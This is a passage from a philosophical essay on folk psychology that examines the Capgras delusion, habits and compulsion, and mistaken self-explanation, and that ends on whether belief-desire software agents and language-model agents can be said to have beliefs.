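The argument for a second factor relies heavily on Tranel's four patients, and Corlett (2019) doubts that they are enough evidence for it. Part of the dispute is about how many other skin responses these patients had lost. If their skin hardly responded to anything, a wife's face would not stand out as the one thing that had changed, and they would be less like the Capgras patients, who responded normally to tones. McKay (2019) replied in *Measles, magic and misidentifications* that two-factor theorists had already dealt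 with one of Corlett's two main challenges and that the other was overstated. Corlett granted that this softened some of his points, but he did not change his mind.

On Coltheart and colleagues' account, people with frontal damage like that of Tranel's patients should briefly believe in an impostor before the evidence leads them to reject the idea. Coltheart and colleagues suggest testing this by asking such people to identify their husbands or wives as soon as possible after the injury. They knew of no study that had done so.

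### The impostor hypothesis in numbers

The third step is an inference to the best explanation. Coltheart and colleagues model it with Bayes' theorem, which gives the rational way to revise one's credences in the light of new evidence. Let *S* be the hypothesis that the woman is a stranger, *W* the hypothesis that she is his wife, and *O* the missing response. Then

*P*(*S* | *O*) / *P*(*W* | *O*) = [*P*(*S*) / *P*(*W*)] × [*P*(*O* | *S*) / *P*(*O* | *W*)].

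The first ratio on the right compares how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, and the second compares how well they explain the evidence. Suppose the man begins with a credence of 1/100 that she is a stranger and 99/100 that she is his wife. A missing response is almost certain if she is a stranger (999/1,000) and very unlikely if she is his wife (1/1,000). Multiplying the ratios gives 1/99 × 999, or about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger. This is a credence of 0.91, so on these figures he has made no mistake so far.

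Then his friends assure him that she is his wife, and he sees his wife's initials engraved in her ring. Suppose the probability of this evidence is 1/100 if she is a stranger and 90/100 if she is his wife. The odds that she is a stranger fall from 10 to about 0.11, and his credence that she is one should fall to about 0.10, so he ought to give up the belief. According to Coltheart and colleagues, the deluded man keeps it because he never accepts the new evidence, and instead ignores it or explains it away.

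McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, objects that the first figure, 1/100, is far too high. If the man sees his wife once a day, a credence of 1/100 means he expects to find an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027 instead, or about once in ten years, which is still generous. The missing response then raises the man's credence that she is a stranger to only 0.21, so a rational man would still believe she was his wife.

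McKay also objects to the timing. If the second factor makes a person unable to revise his beliefs, it can't be present when the first one strikes, or he would never adopt the delusion. It would have to arrive soon afterwards, before his wife and friends began to argue with him. Someone who couldn't revise his beliefs also ought to have trouble updating ordinary ones, such as what the weather is like. Coltheart and colleagues can answer this last point, because they think the system for revising beliefs is weakened rather than destroyed. It can handle occasional odd thoughts, but not evidence that recurs every time he looks at his wife. They cite AR, a woman who believed after a stroke that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear, which activates much of the right side of the brain, she acknowledged the arm as her own, but the delusion was back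 two hours later.

Another of McKay's objections seems weaker. He points out that the response is still missing when the friends speak up, and he doubts that their testimony could outweigh its absence. With the figures above, their testimony does outweigh it, because the calculation already includes the missing response. The objection would succeed with different figures, and nobody has measured the real ones.

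McKay himself proposes that the second factor is a bias towards hypotheses that explain the evidence well, however implausible they were to begin with. A person with this bias gives too little weight to his prior credences. Even a small bias has a large effect. Suppose the man's starting point gives 98% weight to his realistic credence and 2% to an even split between the hypotheses. His credence in the stranger is then 0.98 × 0.00027 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.0103, and the missing response raises it back up to 0.91. McKay, who also sets the bias at 0.02, gets the same final figure. His proposal avoids the timing problem, since the man could have had the bias for years. But a bias of this size only explains how the belief starts. The friends' testimony, at the strength assumed above, would still lower the man's credence to about 0.10. To keep the delusion, he would need a stronger bias or a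 mind that counts the missing response as fresh evidence each time he sees her.

Some independent evidence suggests a bias. In a 1988 experiment, people watched an experimenter draw beads from a hidden jar and had to decide whether it was the jar with 85 red beads and 15 yellow or the one with the colours reversed. Deluded participants decided sooner than others, nearly half of them after a single bead. McKay recognises that this doesn't show that deluded people ignore prior credences. If the two jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, and a person who ignores prior credences will get the same answer as a person who uses them properly. He suggests repeating the experiment with jars that aren't equally likely at the start.

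A more basic problem with both versions is that they include only two hypotheses. Hirstein and Ramachandran's question about the lost warmth suggests a third, that the woman is the man's wife and the crash has changed how he responds to her. This explains the missing response as well as the stranger hypothesis does, and it is more plausible. If he starts with a credence of 0.05 in this hypothesis and 0.01 in the stranger hypothesis, he ends up with 0.82 and 0.16. So a two-factor theorist has to explain why the man's unconscious reasoning leaves out the true explanation. Coltheart and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover where hypotheses come from, so part of the neighbour's question, why the man has *this* belief, remains unanswered.

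### Prediction errors

Corlett prefers a theory based on prediction errors, which are mismatches between what the brain expects and what happens. These errors drive learning, and dopamine signals some of them. If error signals occur when nothing important has happened, or if the brain gives them too much weight, a person may learn things that aren't true.

A simple learning rule shows why the weight, *k*, matters: new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (what happened − what was expected). A man might expect to feel 10 units of warmth on seeing his wife, but feel only 2. If *k* is 0.1, his estimate drops to 9.2, and he might put the episode down to tiredness. If *k* is 0.9, it drops to 2.8, so one meeting has overturned what he learned in years of marriage. In the full theory, errors that persist at a low level pass upwards until the brain revises some larger assumption, such as who the woman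 is.

On this theory, one disruption could be enough to cause a delusion, because the same faulty signals make the world seem strange and push the person to revise his beliefs. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (2016) nevertheless describes the conflict with two-factor theories as more apparent than real, because they operate at different levels of explanation. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (2015) also argues that the two can be combined, and McKay thinks the bias he proposes is broadly consistent with the prediction-error theory. That makes sense, because a brain that gives too much weight to new errors gives too little to existing beliefs. But the two theories can't be entirely compatible if one needs an independent second impairment and the other doesn't.

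The prediction-error theory has more difficulty explaining why delusions last. A man who learns too readily from surprises should also learn from the surprise of hearing all his friends contradict him. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, published in 2025, contains a possible answer, though it is about people with schizophrenia who feel that their thoughts or actions aren't their own. It proposes that only particular predictions go wrong. These predictions keep producing false errors, which eventually force the person to replace a higher-level assumption with a delusional belief. This would also explain why a delusion can be confined to one subject. Applied to the teacher, it implies that his friends argued with him only some of the time, while the error recurred whenever his wife walked into the room.

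Recent work has paid more attention to what delusions are about. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* (2024) links different faults in learning, such as learning from irrelevant events or overestimating how quickly the world changes, to different kinds of belief. According to the paper, there is still no coherent account connecting what delusions are like for the people who have them with their mental, neural and social causes. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader theory of the same family.

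The older idea that an abnormal experience alone is enough to cause a delusion has also come back. Ema Sullivan-Bissett thinks theorists should treat this one-factor view as the default for delusions with a single theme, although *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (2024), which she co-wrote, accepts that the two-factor view is probably the current orthodoxy. The one-factor view fits folk psychology best, since the patient would then be responding to a strange experience as anyone does. Its defenders have to explain how the experience of Tranel's patients differs from that of people with the Capgras delusion.

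### Whether delusions are beliefs

All these theories assume that the teacher *believes* his wife is dead. The American Psychiatric Association's manual also defines a delusion as a false belief, which someone reaches by incorrect inference and holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and the disagreement of almost everyone else. But many philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all.

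They point out that beliefs normally respond to evidence, fit in with a person's other beliefs, and guide what he does and feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Psychopathology* notes that delusions are often poorly connected with a person's other beliefs and may lack the emotion that should go with them. A man who thought a stranger had taken his father's place would presumably be alarmed and want to know where his father was, but DS called the stranger "a nice guy". He also had no better evidence that the man was an impostor than the way he looked. So perhaps DS was in a state other than belief, closer to imagining or to having a thought he couldn't get rid of.

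Lisa Bortolotti rejected this argument in a 2009 book, replying that ordinary beliefs fail the same standards. Healthy people cling to opinions about their own talents despite the evidence, and a man may believe that flying is safe and still grip the armrest throughout take-off. If we don't conclude that he lacks the belief, we shouldn't conclude that DS lacks his just because DS behaves inconsistently. Murphy (2012), in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, finds this convincing and agrees that Bortolotti's opponents set the standard for having a belief too high.

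The reply defeats the general argument, but it leaves room for doubt about particular people, because some fail the standard slightly and others almost completely. The nervous passenger, who still buys a ticket, fails it only slightly. The teacher's conviction affected his feelings and led him to court, so there seems to be no good reason to deny that it was a belief. DS is a harder case, because he had no trouble with his father on the telephone, and his father said that even after the China story DS had accepted him only "intellectually". On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about what DS believed, and patients like him are probably the best support for that view.

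### How people recognise a delusion

If delusions are beliefs, something besides falsity must distinguish them from other beliefs, because many ordinary beliefs are also false. A delusion may not even have to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's example of a man whose jealousy is pathological even though his wife really is unfaithful.

Murphy suggests that people call a belief a delusion when they can't explain it in any folk psychological terms. Folk psychology can explain a lot of irrationality, such as why a mother believes that her guilty son is innocent, or why a man who can't afford a house expects to buy one. It offers no comparable explanation for a man who says that his wife is a double. Murphy's suggestion explains Jaspers's example, because we are puzzled by how the jealous man came by his belief, whether or not it is true. It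 also explains an exemption in the psychiatric definition that can look arbitrary. Psychiatrists don't count a strange religious belief as a delusion if the person's community shares it. On Murphy's account, such a belief is exempt because everyone understands how people pick up beliefs from those around them.

If Murphy is right, the circularity that threatens the normal-cases argument also affects delusions, and folk psychology's failure to explain them would not be a discovery. Its success in predicting what the teacher does *after* he acquires the belief would still be informative, because Murphy's suggestion does not guarantee it.

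Hutto (2016), in *A Reconciliation for the Future of Psychiatry*, considers a stronger claim, which he attributes to the philosopher George Graham. On this view, rationality is part of having a mind, so folk psychology provides the only standard for recognising a *mental* disorder. Neuroscience may show what has "gummed up" a person's reasoning, but it can't establish whether that reasoning is disordered. Murphy defended nearly the opposite position in 2006. He wanted scientists who study the mind to decide for themselves what counts as mental, even though this would make blindness a mental disorder.

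The Capgras research gives Graham some support. DS's parents took him to the researchers mainly because he called them impostors. If skin responses had been the standard, Tranel's patients would have counted as having the same disorder as DS, although they knew who their families were. DS differed from them in a belief, which people noticed by everyday means. But this concerns how people find a disorder. Studying skin responses then revealed something that reflecting on the teacher's reasons could not have, and it connected his delusion with prosopagnosia, which nobody would call a failure of rationality.

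Hutto also rejects Graham's view in its pure form, because there is much more to the mind than rationally related beliefs and desires. He objects equally to Murphy's version of the scientific view, which he thinks assumes without good reason that all the important causes are in the brain. He wants a broader science of the mind that includes folk psychology but is no longer constrained by it. Researchers who study the Capgras delusion, at least, already work much like this.

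### Beliefs in the computational explanations

Churchland complained that folk psychology leaves mental illness unexplained, and the Capgras delusion supports his complaint. He also expected the science that did explain it to do without beliefs, but so far it hasn't. Coltheart and colleagues explain how a hypothesis becomes a belief and why the patient doesn't revise it. The prediction-error theorists begin with signals in the brain, but they too set out to explain a belief with a particular content. Without that content, they couldn't distinguish a man who thinks his wife is a double from a man who thinks he is dead.

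McKay treats a belief as a credence above 0.5 and calls the threshold arbitrary, so his model's explanation depends on the credences. A defender of the replacement view could therefore answer that "belief" is only a convenient label here. But a credence of 0.91 that this woman is a stranger is still a propositional attitude, so replacing all-or-nothing beliefs with degrees of belief would correct folk psychology without eliminating it.

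The two-factor account gives the identity view some support, because it describes one belief that has its own causes and persists while most of the patient's other beliefs stay as they were. Ramsey and colleagues said folk psychology requires this kind of separateness. AR lost a single delusion for two hours and then regained it. However, the ice water stimulated a large part of her brain, and Coltheart and colleagues think it boosted her ability to revise beliefs in general. Nobody has found the state that was her belief about the arm or shown that it was a sentence.

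Coltheart and colleagues also hope to refute Fodor, who doubted that any computational theory could explain how people draw on everything they know to reach beliefs. They haven't done so, because their model starts with two hypotheses and the relevant evidence already selected, and Fodor's problem was how a mind selects them.

The levels view can accept all of this research. The probabilities in the Bayesian model are the modellers' illustrations, and the model might describe a pattern in how patients reason without describing anything encoded in their brains. Egan's version fits best because she takes beliefs to be inner causes, as these theories do, but makes no claim about the form in which the brain stores them. Dennett's version fits the teacher well enough, but it would face a problem if researchers could show that the state that makes DS call his father an impostor persists while they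 talk on the telephone, and merely has no effect until DS sees his father's face. There would then be a fact about what DS believes that his behaviour on the telephone would not reveal.

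## Habit, compulsion and mistaken self-explanation

The teacher with the Capgras delusion had a strange belief and acted on it in an ordinary way. In habits and compulsions, by contrast, people may have ordinary beliefs that don't seem to explain what they do. For example, a woman may pick up her umbrella on a cloudless morning even though her beliefs about the weather are sensible. Psychologists who study animal learning have a test for such actions, and computational models in which states very like belief and desire control behaviour only some of the time.

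### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. An onlooker would say that it wants food and believes that pressing will bring some, but it may press only because pressing was rewarded before, without anticipating food. As long as nothing changes, both explanations predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, experimenters make the food unattractive while the animal is away from the lever, for example by pairing it with poison, and then see whether the animal still presses. They deliver no food during this devaluation test, because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that pressing now has an unpleasant result.

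*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version, in which mice had pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had earned, and before another they could drink a different flavour. They drank about the same amount each time. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour that the lever used to deliver.

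According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams was the first to find that moderately trained animals respond to the change in the food, while animals with much more training keep pressing. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to the change and habitual if it doesn't. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference in terms of memory, saying that an animal has a representation of the goal in mind when it performs a goal-directed action but not when it performs a habit.

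*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) comes very near the belief-desire principle when it describes goal-directed behaviour as reflecting knowledge of what our actions typically produce and our current motivation for those outcomes.

A similar test could apply to Mellor and his tap. If he still reaches for the tap whenever he goes to the sink, even though he knows the water company has cut off the supply, then his belief that water flows only through open taps probably did little to make him reach for it on other mornings either.

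Failing to respond to devaluation isn't always a sign of habit, though. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the devaluation after two or eight training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. The rats with 31 sessions still told their own lever apart from an unfamiliar one, but the rats with two or eight didn't. Perhaps these rats hadn't yet learned what the lever did, and so lacked the belief that would have made them stop.

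### Planning and stored values

Computational psychologists explain the results with two ways of choosing. A planner has a model of the world, which includes what each action leads to, and it works out the value of an action from the present value of its result. The alternative is to store a single value for each action and adjust it after each attempt. (The technical terms are "model-based" and "model-free".)

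Suppose that food is worth 1 to a rat and resting is worth 0.1. Each time the rat presses, the stored value of pressing moves a tenth of the way towards the reward it gets:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

If the stored value starts at 0, thirty rewarded presses raise it to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. The experimenter then pairs the food with poison, away from the lever, so that the food is now worth −1.

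| | Value of pressing, by planning | Stored value of pressing | Value of resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 1 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| After the poison | −1 | 0.96 | 0.1 |

A rat that plans looks up what pressing the lever leads to, finds that it is the poisoned food, and rests. A rat that relies on stored values keeps pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change the value stored for pressing. When no food arrives, that value shrinks by a tenth with each press, and the rat stops only after 22 presses. If the experimenter delivered the poisoned food, the rat would stop after six presses.

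Acting on stored values is faster than planning, especially when a goal is many steps away. When the world stays the same, both usually lead to the same choice.

The planner has fairly exact counterparts of a belief and a desire. One entry in its model says that pressing brings food, and another says what food is worth. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, the first of these should change, and if he poisons the food, only the second should. This is a small example of the separateness that Ramsey and colleagues said folk psychology requires. The stored value of 0.96 has no such parts. It isn't a belief that pressing brings food, since the same number could have come from water, and it isn't a desire for food, since it stays at 0.96 when the rat no longer wants any. (Active inference models of decisions, by contrast, do keep the two apart.)

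### Compulsion and weaker planning

Habits have been hard to produce in people experimentally. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that all failed to create habits through extended practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that even apparent successes may not show habits, because people who keep responding may still want the outcome if the experiment didn't make it unattractive.

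Researchers who study compulsion have therefore relied heavily on the two-step task, a game that measures planning. In the version that Gillan and colleagues used, a player first chooses between two images. The left image leads to a blue pair of images 70% of the time and to an orange pair 30% of the time, and the right image has the reverse odds. She then picks an image from the pair she has reached and wins either 25 cents or nothing. The chance of winning with each blue or orange image drifts between 25% and 75% over 200 rounds, so she has to keep track of which ones are paying.

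The most informative rounds are those with an unlikely event. Suppose she picks the left image, lands on the orange pair against the odds, and wins. As *The choice-wide behavioral association study* explains, a stored-value learner will tend to pick the left image again, because it has just led to a win. A planner will tend to switch to the right image, because it usually leads to the orange pair. If the best orange image now wins 70% of the time and the best blue one 40%, the right image has a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 chance of leading to a win, and the left one only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49.

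People seem to do some of each. Their brain activity suggests that they learn which routes are usual. In *On the effects of impulsivity and compulsivity on neural correlates*, Dück, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical brain activity from 238 people during the task and found that one response was larger after the rare transitions.

Gillan and colleagues gave the task online to 548 people from the general population, who also filled in questionnaires. Planning was 14% weaker for each additional standard deviation in people's scores for symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Depression and anxiety showed no such link. The OCD result was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), and it was not significant when the researchers fitted a fuller computational model. But it appeared again in a second sample of 1,413 people, along with similar links to eating disorders, alcohol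 addiction and impulsivity. The researchers then grouped all 209 questions by how people's answers correlated. Each additional standard deviation in scores on the group they called "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought" predicted 17% weaker planning. Scores on the other two groups, one about anxiety and depression and one about social withdrawal, did not predict weaker planning.

The effect is modest. If it is linear, as it seemed to be, someone two standard deviations above average in compulsivity still does about two-thirds as much planning as the average person. The study also did not find stronger habits. The task's measure of reliance on stored values was unrelated to any of the symptoms, although Gillan and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't predict performance on a devaluation test, while the planning measure does.

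Later results are mixed. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that earlier patient studies found less planning in OCD, binge eating and stimulant addiction. But *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, which examined 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both, found that planning was related to how compulsive patients said they were, but not to whether they had an OCD diagnosis. This supports the original finding but suggests that the diagnosis is a poor way to identify the people to whom the finding applies. In 2025, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* found no link between the severity of people's alcohol problems and their balance of planning and stored values.

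It is also now less clear what the two-step task measures. Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, fit people's choices in two data sets better by adding to the model a tendency to repeat earlier choices and a tendency to explore. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found that damage to a region at the front of the brain impaired planning in a board game, but even people without the damage showed no evidence of planning in the two-step task. So a low score on the two-step task could mean that someone plans badly or that she didn't bother to plan.

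If the link is real, it helps a little to explain why the woman goes back nine times to check for her umbrella. She knows she has it, but this knowledge may influence her actions less than it would most people's. Her neighbour would be more likely to assume that she isn't sure, and she might come to think so herself. Gillan and colleagues mention an experiment in which OCD patients made up reasons for their habitual responses. They suggest that a person who keeps feeling an urge to wash her hands may infer that she must be worried about hygiene. The obsession would then be partly a mistaken explanation of the compulsion. They also consider whether obsessive thoughts are themselves habits, but nobody has yet followed patients for long enough to find out.

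### Reasons that weren't the reasons

Healthy people also give mistaken explanations of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

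In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named things, such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the words but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who give such reasons work out a plausible cause and report it, without looking inward. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and rate her in four ways. The experimenters had varied five details in the file, such as the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee. The women reported how each detail had affected their ratings, and other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how each would affect them. The guesses closely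 matched the women's reports, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were right about what influenced ratings of intelligence. For the other three ratings, the correlations between the women's reports and the actual influences were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

Critics disputed that study's statistics, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers knew something about their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

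*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more philosophical objection that the stocking study tests whether people know the *causes* of a decision, not whether they can introspect on the decision itself. A shopper might be right that she compared the four pairs and that the last pair felt softest, but she doesn't know why it felt softest. This objection seems correct, but it doesn't make her explanation correct, because when people say they chose something for its quality, they usually mean that the quality made the difference.

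*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's general conclusion. Its studies had 1,144 participants in all. In the main studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices, so participants probably weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had done.

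These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues put every attribute on the screen and told participants beforehand to notice how they chose. People might deliberately weigh size and traffic noise, but not the position of a stocking. They may know fairly well how they used the considerations they had in mind, but hardly anything about influences that never struck them as reasons. *People confabulate with high confidence* adds that people confidently invent reasons when they had little evidence for their decision, as with four identical pairs of stockings. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that the ignorance comes from inattention and that training could reduce it.

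### Defending the face one rejected

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but that no experimental programme had continued its work. Their own method, which they call choice blindness, can show mistakes in individuals and not just in group averages. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original study, in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. In three of each participant's fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% on any measure. The reasons they gave for swapped photographs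 were as detailed and confident as their reasons for real choices, and some referred to features that only the rejected face had.

It is now doubtful how many of them were fooled. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped landscapes and other colour photographs on a computer while measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise.

The 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% with those they identified after the researchers explained the trick. Their pupils had widened even at the swaps they identified only later. Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of it. The results were weaker for faces. Another 23 people reported 60% of those swaps at the time and 72% in all, and afterwards each identified about two unswapped photographs as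 swapped.

Whether people speak up also depends on what they think of the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, by Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, a fake computer error interrupted the task, and an actor came in to fix it. At the next swap, 44% of participants reported it if the actor had seemed incompetent, and 11% if he had seemed competent. The difference was no longer significant by the last swap.

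Much of choice blindness may therefore have an ordinary explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Participants thought the experimenter knew what he was doing, or that they had pressed the wrong key, and didn't want to make a fuss. Someone who defends the wrong photograph out of politeness isn't mistaken about her own mind. But participants do seem to have missed some of the face swaps, and the reasons they gave for those choices can't have been their real ones.

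### A shovel for the chicken shed

Split-brain patients provide the clearest cases of people sincerely giving wrong reasons for their actions. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. According to *A little history goes a long way*, the patients seemed so ordinary afterwards that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the bundle was for. Careful tests showed that visual information reaching one half of the brain was often unavailable to the other.

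*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to point to matching cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Another patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas". *Split-Brain* notes that his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

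The experimenters knew why the left hand chose the shovel, because they had controlled which picture reached each hemisphere. The patient's explanation was a reasonable guess from the information available to his speaking hemisphere.

It is less clear what such cases show about other people. There are few patients, and *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* reports that over time they find other ways to share information between the hemispheres. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. If there are two, the one that speaks is giving an honest but mistaken account of the other. If there is one, the patient has information that guides his hand but that he can't report. On either account, folk psychology can explain the left hand's choice quite well once somebody knows about the snow, but the patient goes wrong when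 he uses it to explain himself.

### Folk psychology used on oneself

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people sometimes apply a theory of mind to themselves, as in Sellars's story about Jones. This weakens one kind of evidence for folk psychology. If the neighbour says that the woman took her umbrella because she expected rain, and she agrees, her agreement may not be independent confirmation, because she may have reached her answer as he did, by thinking of a plausible reason. Morris and colleagues give us reason to trust her more when she was deliberately weighing the forecast against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

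But mistaken self-explanations don't show that people lack beliefs and desires. The shopper could be wrong about why she chose the last pair of stockings but still want good stockings and believe that these are good. A wrong explanation can also become partly true. Grassi and colleagues cite earlier reports that people's preferences shift after they are given an option they didn't choose. Someone who has just argued for a face she rejected may come to prefer it.

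### One system among several, or common knowledge

Habit and self-deception can be read as part of folk psychology, with experiments only filling in the details, because people knew about both without laboratory research. They say "force of habit" when a man drives to the office he moved out of last month, and they know that drinkers may drink without enjoying it and that everyone tends to flatter themselves. Morton's how-to manual could include all of this. Even the devaluation test is a more precise version of an everyday question about whether someone would still do something if they no longer wanted the result.

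This is right about the categories, but it makes folk psychology sound better informed than it is. Knowing that habits exist doesn't tell the neighbour which actions are habits, and if he says "habit" only after his prediction has failed, he hasn't predicted anything. Common opinion about what influences people can also be badly wrong. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. The participants denied that the others had affected them, and people who only heard about the experiments also thought bystanders would make no difference.

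The alternative reading, that the belief-desire principle is true of one system among several, gives a more specific prediction of when the principle should fail. This is after long practice, when the result has lost its value and the person hasn't yet experienced the new result of her action. The normal-cases argument now has an independent way to identify the difficult cases, which it lacked before, because an experimenter can classify an action as a habit without asking whether folk psychology explains it. But these cases aren't abnormal, since everyone has habits. The same healthy woman may fit the principle when she plans a journey but not when she picks up her umbrella on the way out.

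I would not put much weight on there being exactly two systems. 

The evidence that there are exactly two is much weaker in people than in rats, given the failed attempts to induce habits and the extra tendencies that Brands and colleagues had to add. This reading also doesn't explain the stockings case, since a shopper may well have acted on a belief and a desire and been wrong only about where the belief came from. Still, it is the better supported reading for habits, and it is compatible with most of the other reading's claims about common knowledge.

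A planner needs separate states for what an action leads to and what the result is worth, which gives the identity view some of its best evidence so far. These states needn't be sentences, and much behaviour may not involve them. The replacement view gets less support than it might seem to. Stored values can guide behaviour without beliefs and desires, but the science that describes these values also has to include planning, which uses close counterparts of both.

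Habits are harder for Dennett to explain. Ordinarily, the intentional stance predicts an overtrained rat as well as it predicts a planner, and the two behave differently only when the food changes. He can reply that the stance must also predict what an animal would do in changed circumstances, so the overtrained rat doesn't really press because it believes food will come. But the woman who takes her umbrella under a clear sky would say at once, if asked, that it isn't going to rain. She has the belief, but it plays no part in her taking the umbrella. Fodor and Egan can describe this easily because they think of beliefs as inner causes that can be inactive on a given occasion.

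## Whether beliefs predict what language models do

Psychologists have to infer what a person or a rat believes from behavior. Some computer programs store a list of beliefs that an engineer wrote, so anyone can read them directly. These programs are the easiest case for the identity view. Language models are a much harder case, because nobody wrote any beliefs into them.

### Software with a list of beliefs

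The philosopher Michael Bratman described people as planning agents, who commit to intentions as well as having beliefs and desires. Computer scientists based a software design on his account. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that the design takes the names of the program's main data structures from folk psychology. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described a working version, along with an air-traffic management system called OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport.

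An agent of this kind has a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the agent adopts a plan as an intention if an event matches the plan's trigger and the agent's beliefs entail the plan's condition. A robot might have a plan to take an umbrella, with going out as the trigger and rain as the condition. If it is about to go out and its list of beliefs includes "it is going to rain", it forms the intention to take the umbrella. It then keeps to that intention without deliberating again at every step, but it can drop the plan if the sky clears. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), designers have to decide how often an agent should reconsider, because an agent that reconsiders constantly is responsive but unstable.

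For this software, the identity view is true by design. An engineer can delete one belief and leave the rest, and can check which belief led to which action. So folk psychology can literally describe a mechanism, though this isn't evidence that it describes the human one. Calling a list "beliefs" doesn't make its entries beliefs, since a programmer could give that name to a list the program never uses.

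### Agents that write their beliefs down

Language agents combine written lists with a language model that does the reasoning. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) focus on the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short biography in English, including its goals. The program records the agent's observations in a file, also in English. A language model rates these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent started with the goal of hosting a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit them.

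Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief apply to such an agent. It tends to do what would bring about a good party if its beliefs were true, which is enough for philosophers who define beliefs and desires as dispositions to act. Its conversations that day are also hard to make sense of without mentioning the party, which should meet Dennett's standard for having beliefs. And the sentences in its file are true or false, affect what it does, and roughly follow the generalisations of folk psychology, as Fodor required. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have English as their language of thought.

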